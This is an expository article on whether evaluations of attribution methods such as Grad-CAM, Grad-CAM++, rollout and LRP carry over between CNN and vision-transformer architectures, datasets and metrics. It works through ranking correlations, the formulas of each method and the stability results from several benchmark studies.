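# Whether evaluations of AI explanations carry over between network architectures, explanation methods and datasets

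## What an explanation-quality result is and what it would mean for it to carry over

Explainable AI (XAI) research develops methods for showing people why a model gave a particular output. Much of this work concerns image classifiers, which are deep neural networks (DNNs) that use millions of learned numbers to turn an image's pixels into a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "heron" or "tractor". People cannot tell from these numbers why the network made a prediction. The usual way to explain one is an attribution method, which scores each pixel by its importance to one output. An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, displays these scores over the image.

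Different attribution methods often produce different maps for the same picture and network, so researchers also try to measure which maps are good. Their results mostly take the form "method A does better than method B" and tend to come from one or two networks and a single collection of images. Anyone who wants to act on such a result will usually have a different network and different images, and so needs to know whether it carries over. Social scientists would call this a question of external validity, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes as whether a relationship still holds when the persons, the setting, the treatment or the outcome change.

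The main difference between networks is their architecture, meaning the types of layer they use and how those layers connect. A convolutional neural network (CNN) builds its representation of an image from small local filters. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and uses attention to compute how much information each patch takes from every other. Most evidence about attribution methods comes from CNNs, although much of computer vision has since moved to transformers.

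### One photograph, from prediction to ranking

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran the evaluation procedure on eight backbones, which are pretrained networks, using 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of the standard ImageNet collection that includes outlines of the objects. Suppose the photograph shows a dog and the backbone is ResNet-50, a widely used CNN. The network scores each class, and the class with the highest score is the one to be explained. An attribution method, such as Grad-CAM, then produces a map for that class. The benchmark takes the absolute values of the map and rescales them to run from 0 to 1, so that maps from different methods are comparable. The drawback is that a pixel that lowered the score for "dog" counts the same as one that raised it.

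Grad-CAM is one of 13 methods in that test, and they fall into four families:

- Gradient methods compute how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly.
- Class activation mapping (CAM) methods, Grad-CAM among them, take the coarse grids of features from a late layer of the network, weight them by their bearing on the class, and stretch the result over the picture.
- Attention methods follow the attention weights of a transformer from layer to layer, so they have nothing to work on in an ordinary CNN.
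- Perturbation methods cover or alter parts of the picture and record how the output changes, without using the network's internals.

One of the benchmark's metrics, the Pointing Game, counts a map as a hit if its strongest pixel lies inside the smallest box around the object, so the dog's map is either a hit or a miss. Over all 1,000 photographs, the share of hits on ResNet-50 was 0.98 for Grad-CAM and 0.82 for Saliency, the simplest gradient method. Sorting all the methods by this share gives a ranking. Because the objects are large and central, a randomly chosen pixel would already score about 0.61, which makes 0.82 much less impressive than it sounds.

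The Pointing Game measures localisation, or how well a map locates the labelled object. Other metrics measure robustness (how little the map changes when the input changes slightly) or faithfulness (how well the map reflects what the network actually used). If a map is faithful, removing the pixels it marks as most important should cause a steep fall in the network's performance. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, measured faithfulness by removing those pixels and averaging the fall over all images.

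People can also do the scoring. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) showed participants only the areas of a picture that an explanation method had selected, asked them to name what the picture showed, and recorded their errors and reaction times. This measures human interpretability, meaning how well people can do a stated task with the explanation.

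Readers can easily overlook that a ranking of explanation methods is often an average over many images. Such a ranking can be accurate for the whole collection and still be a poor guide to which method will give the better map for the next image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) used one small CNN to rank four attribution methods and an edge detector separately for each of 10,000 small images. They then measured agreement between the images' rankings, where 1 means that all the rankings are the same and 0 means that they agree no more than random rankings would. The highest agreement under any metric was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector, which does not use the network. A common threshold for reliable agreement is 0.65. The average scores were nevertheless precise, because they covered 10,000 images. Tomsett and colleagues offered their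 figures as an illustration from a single model. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) also measures agreement between images, on the grounds that a ranking shared by most test images will probably hold for new ones.

Some benchmarks also average across metrics. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues ranked each method on six metrics and averaged the ranks. On a vision transformer, Grad-CAM and a smoothed version of integrated gradients tied at 3.33, although Grad-CAM's maps were nearly three times as sensitive to small changes in the input.

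### Five inputs, and how they combine

The 0.98 for Grad-CAM therefore depends on the network, the attribution method, the data, the metric, and the person or machine that uses the explanation. The user is easy to forget with the Pointing Game, since nobody uses the map for anything, but matters once an explanation is used for a task.

A study can show that a result generalizes only across the conditions it varied. Matteucci and Neumann (2026), in *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, divide a study's conditions into fixed and random factors. They define external validity as the probability that two independent repeats of the same size, each with fresh draws of the random factors, give results within a stated tolerance of each other. Nishankar and colleagues varied the network and fixed the photographs, so their results provide evidence about other networks but little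 about X-rays. The definition assumes random draws from a known population, whereas benchmark builders pick networks that are popular or represent a type. Eight hand-picked networks are therefore probably weaker evidence about a ninth than eight random ones would be.

Varying several inputs in the same study can separate main effects from interactions. A main effect is the difference one input makes, averaged over the others. An interaction occurs when that difference depends on another input, for example when changing the method worsens the result for one network but doesn't affect another. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, give a small example with real numbers. They trained three CNNs to classify chest X-rays and made maps of the same X-rays before and after the stage of training that adjusts the whole network to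 the task. The score is the area that both maps highlight divided by the area that either highlights, so 1 would mean that the highlighted region did not move. They used only the 2,430 X-rays that all three networks classified correctly both times.

| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.134 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.009 |
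| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.136 |

Both methods belong to the CAM family. Averaged over the three networks, the overlap is 0.67 with LayerCAM and 0.57 with Grad-CAM++, and this difference is the main effect of the method. The drop from LayerCAM to Grad-CAM++ is over 0.13 for two of the networks but almost nothing for DenseNet201. This is an interaction between method and network, and it is large enough to change which network comes first. The network also has a main effect. Averaged over the two methods, the overlap is 0.45 for ResNet50V2, 0.69 for DenseNet201 and 0.71 for InceptionV3. Elangovan and Ting found every difference between networks statistically significant. Their test covers variation between X-rays, but training the same three networks again might still change the numbers.

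Results carry over when the main effects are large compared with the interactions. If the interactions dominate, the best method depends on the network.

### Score, ranking and direction

"Carries over" can mean three things, and the table has an example of each. The score may stay about the same, as it does for DenseNet201 (0.699 and 0.690). The ranking of the networks may also carry over, though here it does so only in part, since the top two change places and ResNet50V2 stays last. Finally, the direction of a finding may carry over. DenseNet201's maps are more stable than ResNet50V2's under both methods, although the margin grows from 0.18 to 0.31. Matteucci and Neumann note that researchers in causal inference and several other fields similarly distinguish generalising the sign of an effect from generalising its size.

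A score is the most demanding thing to ask for, and often the least useful, because many metrics have no natural unit. Most of the literature therefore compares rankings, and the usual tool is Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ methods without ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a method's rank in one setting and its rank in the other. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones give about 0, and a complete reversal gives −1.

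Suppose methods A, B, C and D rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on one network and 2, 1, 4, 3 on another. Each has moved by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4, and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. Duan and colleagues count correlations above 0.8 as strong, 0.6 to 0.8 as moderate and anything lower as weak, so this example is at the bottom of the moderate band. Matteucci and Neumann separate three questions about a ranking: whether a given item keeps its place, whether the top group keeps its members, and whether the order as a whole is consistent. Here no method keeps its place, but the top two are still A and B, and four of the six pairwise comparisons are unchanged. The first network's ranking would therefore be good enough for choosing a shortlist of two methods for the second network, but not for choosing the best one.

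Short lists also produce high correlations by chance. Of the 24 possible orders of four methods, five correlate with a given order at 0.6 or more, or about one in five. With ten methods, the chance is below one in twenty. Near-ties can instead lower a correlation when the scores have barely changed. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods that Nishankar and colleagues could apply scored at least 0.92 in the Pointing Game. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 among them can change the ranking without any change that a user would notice, so a correlation is hard to interpret without the underlying scores.

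The X-ray example shows why the wording matters. The architectures' ranking did not completely reverse, although Elangovan and Ting describe the result that way. A complete reversal would have put ResNet50V2 first. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.5, which is weak evidence either way with only three networks. Their narrower point, that a claim about stability has to specify the attribution method, still holds.

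### How narrow the tests have been

Duan and colleagues listed the networks and datasets used in 15 earlier studies, published between 2014 and 2023, most of which either introduced an attribution method or evaluated several. Six studies used one network, seven used two, and two used three. None used a vision transformer. Six used ImageNet as their only dataset, and only three considered whether their evaluations were consistent. Integrated gradients, still one of the most widely used methods, is listed with one network and one dataset.

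Studies this narrow can contradict one another without anyone having made a mistake. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) compared the conclusions of 18 evaluation studies and found that some methods, such as Grad-CAM, were rated well or badly depending on the set-up. The networks, data and metrics all differed from study to study, so nobody can tell from the published conclusions which of them caused the disagreement.

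Tests have become wider since, though each is wide in its own direction:

| Benchmark | Attribution methods | Networks | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | 8 | 6, all CNNs | 4 |
| Klein and colleagues, images only | 17 | 3 architectures, one a transformer | 3 |
| Kowsar and colleagues | 11 | 3, two of them transformers | 11 |
| Nishankar and colleagues | 13 | 8, most of them transformers | 1 |

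The totals make these designs look slightly broader than they are. Duan and colleagues ran 13 of the 24 possible pairings of network and dataset, and they tested two of their six networks on only one dataset, of aerial photographs. The effects of those two networks therefore can't be separated from the effects of using aerial photographs. They left out transformers because, they say, most attribution methods were built for CNNs. Kowsar and colleagues say that existing benchmarks typically stay within one architecture family or dataset. Their own study covers many medical datasets but includes only one CNN.

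All four rely on automated metrics, so they vary the user of the explanation less than any other input. Human studies are also rare in the wider literature. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large bibliographic database, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, and could confirm a study with human participants in only 128 of them, or 0.7%. An earlier survey, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), found such studies in one paper in five, while a further third of papers offered only hand-picked examples. The figures differ partly because the older survey covered a few hundred papers from leading conferences, while Suh and colleagues included every paper that matched their keywords and counted a human study only if the title or abstract hinted at one, which must have missed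 some. They estimate that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share only to 7%. Of the 128 studies, 13 do not state how many people took part, and many recruited college students to judge explanations meant for doctors, pilots or security experts.

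## What each attribution method assumes about the network

In the chest X-ray example, the same three CNNs ranked differently under LayerCAM than under Grad-CAM++. Such interactions between method and architecture are unsurprising, because each attribution method uses particular parts of a network, and architectures differ in whether they have those parts and what the parts do. A transformer, for example, represents each patch of the picture as a token, which is a list of numbers. The original ViT adds a class token, which belongs to no patch, and computes all the class scores from it.

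A change of architecture can therefore make a method impossible to apply. It can also change what the result means even though the method still runs, which is harder to notice because the attribution map still looks normal.

| Method | What it needs from the network |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | A gradient from the class score back to the pixels |
| Integrated Gradients | The same, plus a baseline picture |
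| RISE | Only the class score for altered pictures |
| Grad-CAM | A layer whose features form a grid and affect the score |
| Grad-CAM++ | The same, plus a denominator that stays away from zero |
| Attention rollout | A token-to-token attention matrix in every layer, and a class token |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | A redistribution rule for every type of layer |

### Methods that use only the input and the score

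Let $F_c(x)$ be the network's score for class $c$ on picture $x$. The plain gradient, also called Saliency, is

$$M(x) = \left|\frac{\partial F_c(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

The gradient can be computed for any network that software can differentiate, but it measures the slope only at a single point. Suppose a score rises with $x$ until $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ has raised the score.

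Integrated Gradients deals with this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline picture $x'$, often a black one, to the real picture:

$$M(x) = (x - x') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so it averages 0.5. The attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the increase in the score.

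SmoothGrad averages the gradient over $N$ copies of the picture, each with fresh random noise $\varepsilon_i$:

$$M(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial F_c(x + \varepsilon_i)}{\partial x}$$

RISE does without gradients. As Englebert (2023), in *Explaining Through Transformer Input Sampling*, describes it, the method makes small random masks, enlarges them to the size of the picture, and adds them up, weighting each mask $m_i$ by its effect on the prediction:

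$$M(x) = \frac{\sum_{i} m_i\, F_c(m_i \odot x)}{N\,\bar{m}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of masks, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and dividing by the average mask $\bar{m}$ corrects for how often each pixel stays visible. RISE runs on any classifier, but in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues it took 0.67 seconds per picture, compared with 0.03 for the plain gradient. It relies on the network giving sensible scores to partly hidden pictures.

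Gradient methods produce identical maps for any two networks that compute the same mathematical function, even if their layers are written differently. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, by Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, calls this useful property implementation invariance. RISE has it too, apart from differences caused by its random masks.

However, different architectures compute different functions, so the quality of the maps can still vary. Nishankar and colleagues measured stability with Max-Sensitivity, the largest change in a map across a few slight changes to the input, so lower is better. The plain gradient scored 0.77 on ResNet-50 and 2.69 on ViT-B/16, a standard ViT with a class token. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, scored 0.24 and 0.70. It reduced the score by a factor of three to four on both networks,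 and the ViT's score was about three times the ResNet's under both methods. The effects of method and network are each much larger than the interaction between them here, and SmoothGrad's advantage carries over between the two networks.

### Why Grad-CAM suits a CNN that averages its features

Grad-CAM grew out of the original CAM method, which works only for CNNs with a particular ending. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a set of feature maps $A^k$, each a coarse grid that records how strongly one feature is present at each of $Z$ locations. The network averages each map over the whole grid and combines the averages with learned weights $w_k^c$:

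$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The second form only reorders the sums, but it writes the score as a total over locations. The bracket is location $(i,j)$'s contribution, and CAM displays these contributions. Researchers had to rebuild and retrain a network with a different ending before they could use CAM on it. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) reports that this raised the classification error of VGG-16, an older CNN, from 30.4% to 33.4%.

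Grad-CAM avoids the retraining by estimating each map's weight from gradients:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

In a network that averages its features, such as ResNet-50, the gradient is $w_k^c/Z$ at every location, so $\alpha_k^c$ is also $w_k^c/Z$. Selvaraju and colleagues used this to prove that Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM on these networks, up to a constant factor and the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

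For example, suppose two feature maps on a grid of four locations have the values (3, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 4), and their class weights are 2 and −1. The four locations contribute 6, 1, 0 and −4, and the average of these, 0.75, is the class score. Grad-CAM's ReLU replaces the −4 with 0, so the map shows 6, 1, 0 and 0. Apart from that change, the map shows exactly how the last layers produced the score.

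The original VGG-16 has several more layers between the last feature maps and the score, so the gradient differs from one location to the next, and averaging it gives only an approximation. Grad-CAM's original justification therefore does not fully hold even for some CNNs.

### What changes with a class token

pytorch_grad_cam's *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models*, a tutorial for a popular software library, explains how to fit Grad-CAM to a ViT. The user discards the class token, arranges the remaining tokens in a grid (144 tokens become 12 × 12), and treats the result as feature maps.

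The choice of layer then matters more than on a CNN. After the last layer of a ViT, only the class token goes on to the classifier. The patch tokens at that point have no influence on the score, so their gradient is zero and Grad-CAM gives an empty map. Cheng (2025) adds that training never shapes these final patch tokens, for the same reason. Nishankar and colleagues therefore used features from the start of the last block, before the class token collects information from the patches through attention:

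$$z_{\text{cls}} = \sum_i \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_{\text{cls}}\, k_i^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) v_i$$

Each patch $i$ supplies a value $v_i$ and a key $k_i$. Attention compares the class token's query $q_{\text{cls}}$ with all the keys, and the softmax turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1. Patches therefore don't count equally, whereas in a plain average they do.

In the four-location example, suppose the class token gives the locations attention weights of 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1. If we hold these weights fixed for simplicity, the contributions become 0.6, 0.7, 0 and −0.4, so the second location now contributes most. The gradient at each location reflects its attention weight, but Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all locations, which loses that information. Its map is still proportional to 6, 1, 0, 0, so it peaks at the first location instead of the second.

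The derivation no longer holds, but the maps may still be useful. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM's strongest pixel still fell within the box around the object for most photographs. Ignoring the attention weights does little harm if the relevant features are strong where the class token attends. The documentation of Captum, another widely used library, nevertheless describes Grad-CAM as designed for CNNs.

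Many newer transformers have no class token. Swin-B restricts attention to windows of neighbouring patches, PVT-v2 reduces the number of patches that each patch can attend to, and MaxViT-S combines attention within local blocks with attention across a sparse global grid. All three end in a 7 × 7 grid of features, much like a CNN. For Grad-CAM, how a network computes the score from its last features may matter more than whether it is a transformer. The 7 × 7 grid has low resolution, though, since each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels of the picture.

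Grad-CAM also assumes that the features at a location describe that part of the picture, which may not be true. EfficientViT, a transformer that replaces softmax attention with a less compute-intensive linear version, also ends in a 7 × 7 grid, yet Grad-CAM's peak there often misses the object. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to linear attention, which lets every location draw on the whole picture. In 20 pictures, they found that the strength of the final features varied across the grid about half as much as in Swin-B (0.29 against 0.56). Their explanation is an inference, and it is incomplete because softmax attention in ViT-B/16 also lets every location draw on the whole picture, yet Grad-CAM works much better there.

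### Grad-CAM++ and a denominator near zero

The designers of Grad-CAM++ wanted better maps for pictures that contain an object several times. Their method replaces the plain average of gradients with a weighted sum of the positive ones:

$$w_k^c = \sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}^{kc}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right), \qquad
\alpha_{ij}^{kc} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}}{2\dfrac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} + \sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}\dfrac{\partial^3 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}}$$

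The second derivative measures how quickly the gradient changes, and the third measures how quickly the second derivative changes. $Y^c$ is the class score or an increasing function of it.

Nishankar and colleagues use this formula to explain why Grad-CAM++ becomes unstable on some transformers. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Under global attention, every patch affects the class score through the same softmax.
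2. The sum in the denominator then collects many terms, some positive and some negative.
3. These terms can cancel the second-order term, so that the denominator passes through zero.
4. Dividing by a number close to zero gives enormous weights, and a slight change to the picture can change their size or sign.

Grad-CAM's gradients pass through the same softmax, but the method only averages them, so its weights stay bounded. Where attention is local, the sum should have fewer terms and the denominator should not get close to zero.

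The stability scores fit this pattern. On ViT-B/16, where attention is global, Max-Sensitivity was 17.18 for Grad-CAM++ and 1.94 for Grad-CAM. On MaxViT-S, it was 1.74 and 0.29. The two methods had similar scores on Swin-B (0.206 and 0.204) and PVT-v2 (0.174 and 0.182).

These are averages, and a few pictures can dominate them. Nishankar and colleagues therefore ran both methods again on 100 pictures with a simpler program of their own, and recorded the whole distribution:

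| Network | Grad-CAM, median (mean) | Grad-CAM++, median (mean) | Grad-CAM++, worst picture | Constant Grad-CAM++ maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.26 (0.32) | 0.19 (0.21) | 0.5 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.24 (0.27) | 2.03 (18.1) | 523 | 12 |
| Swin-B | 0.18 (0.20) | 0.18 (0.20) | 0.6 | 0 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.15 (0.20) | 0.15 (0.18) | 1.7 | 0 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.25 (0.29) | 0.77 (1.53) | 11.5 | 78 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.89 (1.49) | 0.71 (276) | 23,000 | 16 |

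On ViT-B/16, a single picture accounts for roughly 30% of the mean for Grad-CAM++. The median of 2.03 is much more representative, and it is still about eight times the median for Grad-CAM. On EfficientViT-B1, the mean of 276 comes almost entirely from one picture, and by the median Grad-CAM++ is slightly more stable than Grad-CAM. On MaxViT-S, 78 of the 100 maps were constant and therefore useless, so the stability figures are of little use for judging that network.

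The rerun also changed the score of plain Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 from 1.94 to 0.27. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this sevenfold difference to the software and the choice of layer. Grad-CAM++ was unstable on this network in both programs, so the instability looks real. The size of its disadvantage is much less certain, because the ratio of the means is about 9 in the main results and 67 in the rerun.

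### Is global attention the cause?

The proposed cause of the instability is more doubtful than the instability itself. Nishankar and colleagues measured how much the maps changed, but they give no values for the denominators, which the argument about the cause depends on.

Another problem with the argument is where the features come from. On Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S, the benchmark applied both CAM methods to the last feature map, which the network computes after all its attention layers. The derivatives in the formula run from that map to the class score, so they pass through no attention, local or global. The argument can therefore apply to ViT-B/16, where the features come from before the last attention step, but it cannot explain why Grad-CAM++ is stable on Swin-B or fails on MaxViT-S.

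The formula that most software uses is also different. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, explain that if $Y^c$ is the exponential of the class score $S^c$, the higher derivatives turn into powers of the first gradient. After cancelling, the weight becomes

$$\alpha_{ij}^{kc} = \frac{1}{2 + \dfrac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}$$

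Most of the implementations Lerma and Lucas found use this version, before cancelling. TorchCAM's code multiplies first gradients together, while code from the Frank Kramer Lab computes second and third derivatives, so two programs called "Grad-CAM++" can compute different things. Lerma and Lucas found the same problem with Grad-CAM, since some programs called Grad-CAM silently drop the negative gradients.

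They also object to the original derivation. It solves for many weights using a single equation per class, which has infinitely many solutions, and it treats the weights as constants although they depend on the features. They compare treating the weights as constants to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ by differentiating both sides with $\alpha$ held fixed, which gives $\alpha = 2x$ instead of the correct $\alpha = x$.

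In practice the weights hardly vary. In one picture that Lerma and Lucas ran through VGG-16, they ranged from about 0.48 to 0.53. With weights this close to one half, Grad-CAM++ is nearly the same as Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed. This would also explain why the two methods are so similar on Swin-B and PVT-v2, whether or not windows play a role. But over 10,000 pictures the most extreme weights were about −1.4 million and 560,000, so the denominator can come very close to zero even in a CNN, which has no attention.

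The simplified formula suggests why Grad-CAM++ is stable on CNNs. The method uses the weight only where the gradient is positive. In VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the features have passed through a ReLU and are never negative, so the denominator is at least 2 wherever the gradient is positive. Extreme weights occur only where the gradient is negative, and the method discards them. Features in a transformer can be negative, so the denominator can reach zero even where the gradient is positive. Negative features could also explain constant maps, because if the weighted sum is negative everywhere, the final ReLU sets the whole map to zero.

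This alternative is also untested, and it would apply only to software that uses the simplified formula. But unlike the other explanation, it predicts that if the instability depends on the sign of the features, Grad-CAM++ should also become unstable on CNNs whose last features can be negative. A benchmark could check this by recording the denominators.

### VarGrad on Swin-B

VarGrad uses the same noisy gradients as SmoothGrad but takes their variance instead of their mean. Its Max-Sensitivity was 0.61 on ResNet-50, 0.86 on PVT-v2 and 73.5 on Swin-B. Nishankar and colleagues hypothesize that Swin-B's value is so high because tokens near the edge of a window can cross into the next one when VarGrad adds noise, which makes the gradients jump.

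The explanation based on windows seems unlikely, because the windows divide up positions in the picture, and noise changes pixel values without moving any token. VarGrad also scored 16.4 on ViT-B/16, which has no windows. A simpler explanation, which Nishankar and colleagues also mention, is that variance gives great weight to extreme values, so a handful of pictures can dominate the average. They ran the test with a single random seed, and more seeds would show how much of the 73.5 is chance.

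### Why rollout stops at the original ViT

Attention rollout multiplies attention matrices together to estimate how much of each patch ends up in the class token:

$$R_L = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_L + I)\,R_{L-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

$A_L$ is the attention matrix of layer $L$, averaged over the layer's parallel attention operations. The identity matrix $I$ stands for the connection that carries each token past the attention step unchanged. The map is the class token's row of the final matrix.

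This calculation requires a square matrix of attention between all tokens in every layer. Swin-B has separate small matrices for its windows, PVT-v2 has matrices with fewer columns than rows, and EfficientViT has no softmax attention matrix. None of these three has a class token, so they also lack the class-token row that rollout reads. Of the eight backbones in the benchmark, only ViT-B/16 has everything that rollout needs. Someone could adapt the formula, for example by averaging over all rows, but the results would be for a new method.

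The formula also leaves out the class score, so a picture of a cat and a dog gets the same map for "cat" as for "dog". Cheng's examples show this failure. Rollout had the best stability score in the benchmark, 0.09, but its maps are nearly flat, so they hardly respond to the picture or to small changes in it. *LeGrad* (2024), a method designed for ViTs, still needs attention maps, but it accounts for the class by taking the gradient of the class score with respect to each layer's attention maps and then pooling the results.

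### Relevance propagation and how a network is written

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and passes it backwards through the network. At each layer, a rule shares out the relevance $R_k$ of each unit among the units that fed into it. One common rule is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^{+})}{\sum_{j} a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^{+})}\,R_k$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$, $w_{jk}$ is the weight that connects it to unit $k$, and $w_{jk}^{+}$ is that weight if positive and zero otherwise. With $\gamma = 0$ the rule treats positive and negative contributions alike. As $\gamma$ grows, it ignores the negative ones.

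The LRP rule suits ordinary layers but not attention, which multiplies two quantities that both depend on the picture. AttnLRP, a version for transformers, adds rules for attention. Where attention weights multiply values, it gives half the relevance to each, and it replaces the softmax with a linear approximation. Nishankar and colleagues report AttnLRP only for ViT-B/16, because the published software has no specific rules for the attention in their other transformers. The software would still produce maps for those networks using generic rules, but they left these results out because a poor score would have reflected the wrong algorithm, not a failure of AttnLRP to carry over. The standard LRP in Captum did not run on any of the transformer families, because each contains a layer type it does not support.

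Rollout is undefined for the newer networks because they lack something it requires. LRP is undefined because it lacks rules for them, but someone could still write these, which Nishankar and colleagues name as future work.

Even where all the rules exist, LRP maps can depend on how a programmer wrote the network. If two inputs both equal 1, and the output is $y = h_1 + h_2$ with $h_1 = 2x_1 - x_2$ and $h_2 = x_2$, then $y = 2$. With a very large $\gamma$, LRP gives $h_1$ and $h_2$ a relevance of 1 each, then passes the relevance of $h_1$ to $x_1$ and that of $h_2$ to $x_2$. But $x_2$ cancels out, so the programmer could write the same function as $y = 2x_1$. Written that way, $x_1$ gets all the relevance and $x_2$ gets none. The plain gradient is 2 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ in both versions.

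Real networks raise this problem with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales and shifts features. Once training is over, it applies the same fixed scaling to every picture, so it can merge with a neighbouring layer. If it follows a layer with weights $w_L$ and bias $b_L$, the merged layer has

$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{w_{BN}}{\sqrt{\sigma + \epsilon}}\,w_L, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{w_{BN}}{\sqrt{\sigma + \epsilon}}\,(b_L - \mu) + b_{BN}$$

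where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the stored mean and variance, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and $w_{BN}$ and $b_{BN}$ are the learned scale and shift. Restructuring a network in this way without changing its function is called canonization. VGG and ResNet need only this step. DenseNet puts a ReLU between the normalisation and the next convolution, so Pahde and colleagues first swap the two, using a modified ReLU with an adjusted threshold, and then merge.

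They compared LRP maps before and after canonization on four CNNs. With one common set of rules, the results were:

| Network | Faithfulness before → after (higher is better) | Sensitivity before → after (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.14 → 0.15 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.12 → 0.21 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.63 → 0.19 |

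Canonization improves the stability of DenseNet-121's maps the most. Before it, they are by far the least stable of the four, and afterwards only ResNet-18's are more stable. EfficientNet-B0's go from the most stable to joint least stable. Canonization does not change what any network computes, so anyone comparing these architectures without it could easily mistake a property of the code for a property of the architecture. But canonization does not always help, and with a different set of rules it reduced faithfulness on EfficientNet-B0 from 0.29 to 0.20.

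The choice of LRP rules also matters. Pahde and colleagues tried 2,592 configurations on VGG-13, with a separate $\gamma$ for each of four groups of layers and with and without canonization. The $\gamma$ for the earliest layers affected stability most, and the best settings differed between metrics. An "LRP" entry in a benchmark table therefore represents only one of many possible configurations, and settings tuned on one network may not suit another.

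Pahde and colleagues left vision transformers to future work. The merging step above would not apply directly to most transformers, because they use layer normalisation, which computes a new mean and variance for each input and so cannot be merged into a fixed layer.

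## How the evaluation metric shapes the result

Most metrics score an explanation map by running the network again on altered pictures, so the score depends partly on how the network responds to the alterations. It also depends on settings the evaluator chooses, such as the colour that replaces a removed pixel.

### Removing and restoring pixels

The most common faithfulness metrics remove pixels in the order of their importance on the map and track the class probability. A network needs a complete grid of pixels, so removing a pixel means overwriting it with some other value. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of the class that the network originally predicted, and $x^{(k)}$ the picture after $k$ removal steps, with the most relevant pixels going first. The deletion score is the average height of the resulting curve:

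$$\text{Del} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(k)})$$

A good map makes the curve fall early, so lower is better. Tomsett and colleagues used the area over the curve instead, averaged over all images:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right) = f(x^{(0)}) - \text{Del}$$

Here, a higher score is better. The two scores rank methods identically on a single network, but their rankings can differ across networks because the starting probability $f(x^{(0)})$ differs. Researchers also run the test with the least relevant pixels first. The probability should then fall slowly, so a low AOPC is good.

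Insertion works the other way round, starting from a blurred copy of the picture and restoring the most relevant pixels first. A large area under the curve is good. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score. However, their written formula for deletion removes the least relevant pixels first, so it produces the same images as insertion in reverse order if both use the same replacement value.

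All these scores rely on the assumption that one ordering of the pixels can be right at every stage. Møller and colleagues show that this holds if the best set of $n$ pixels is always contained in the best set of $n+1$. If, for example, pixel A is the most informative on its own, but B and C together are more informative than any pair that includes A, no single map can be best for both one pixel and two.

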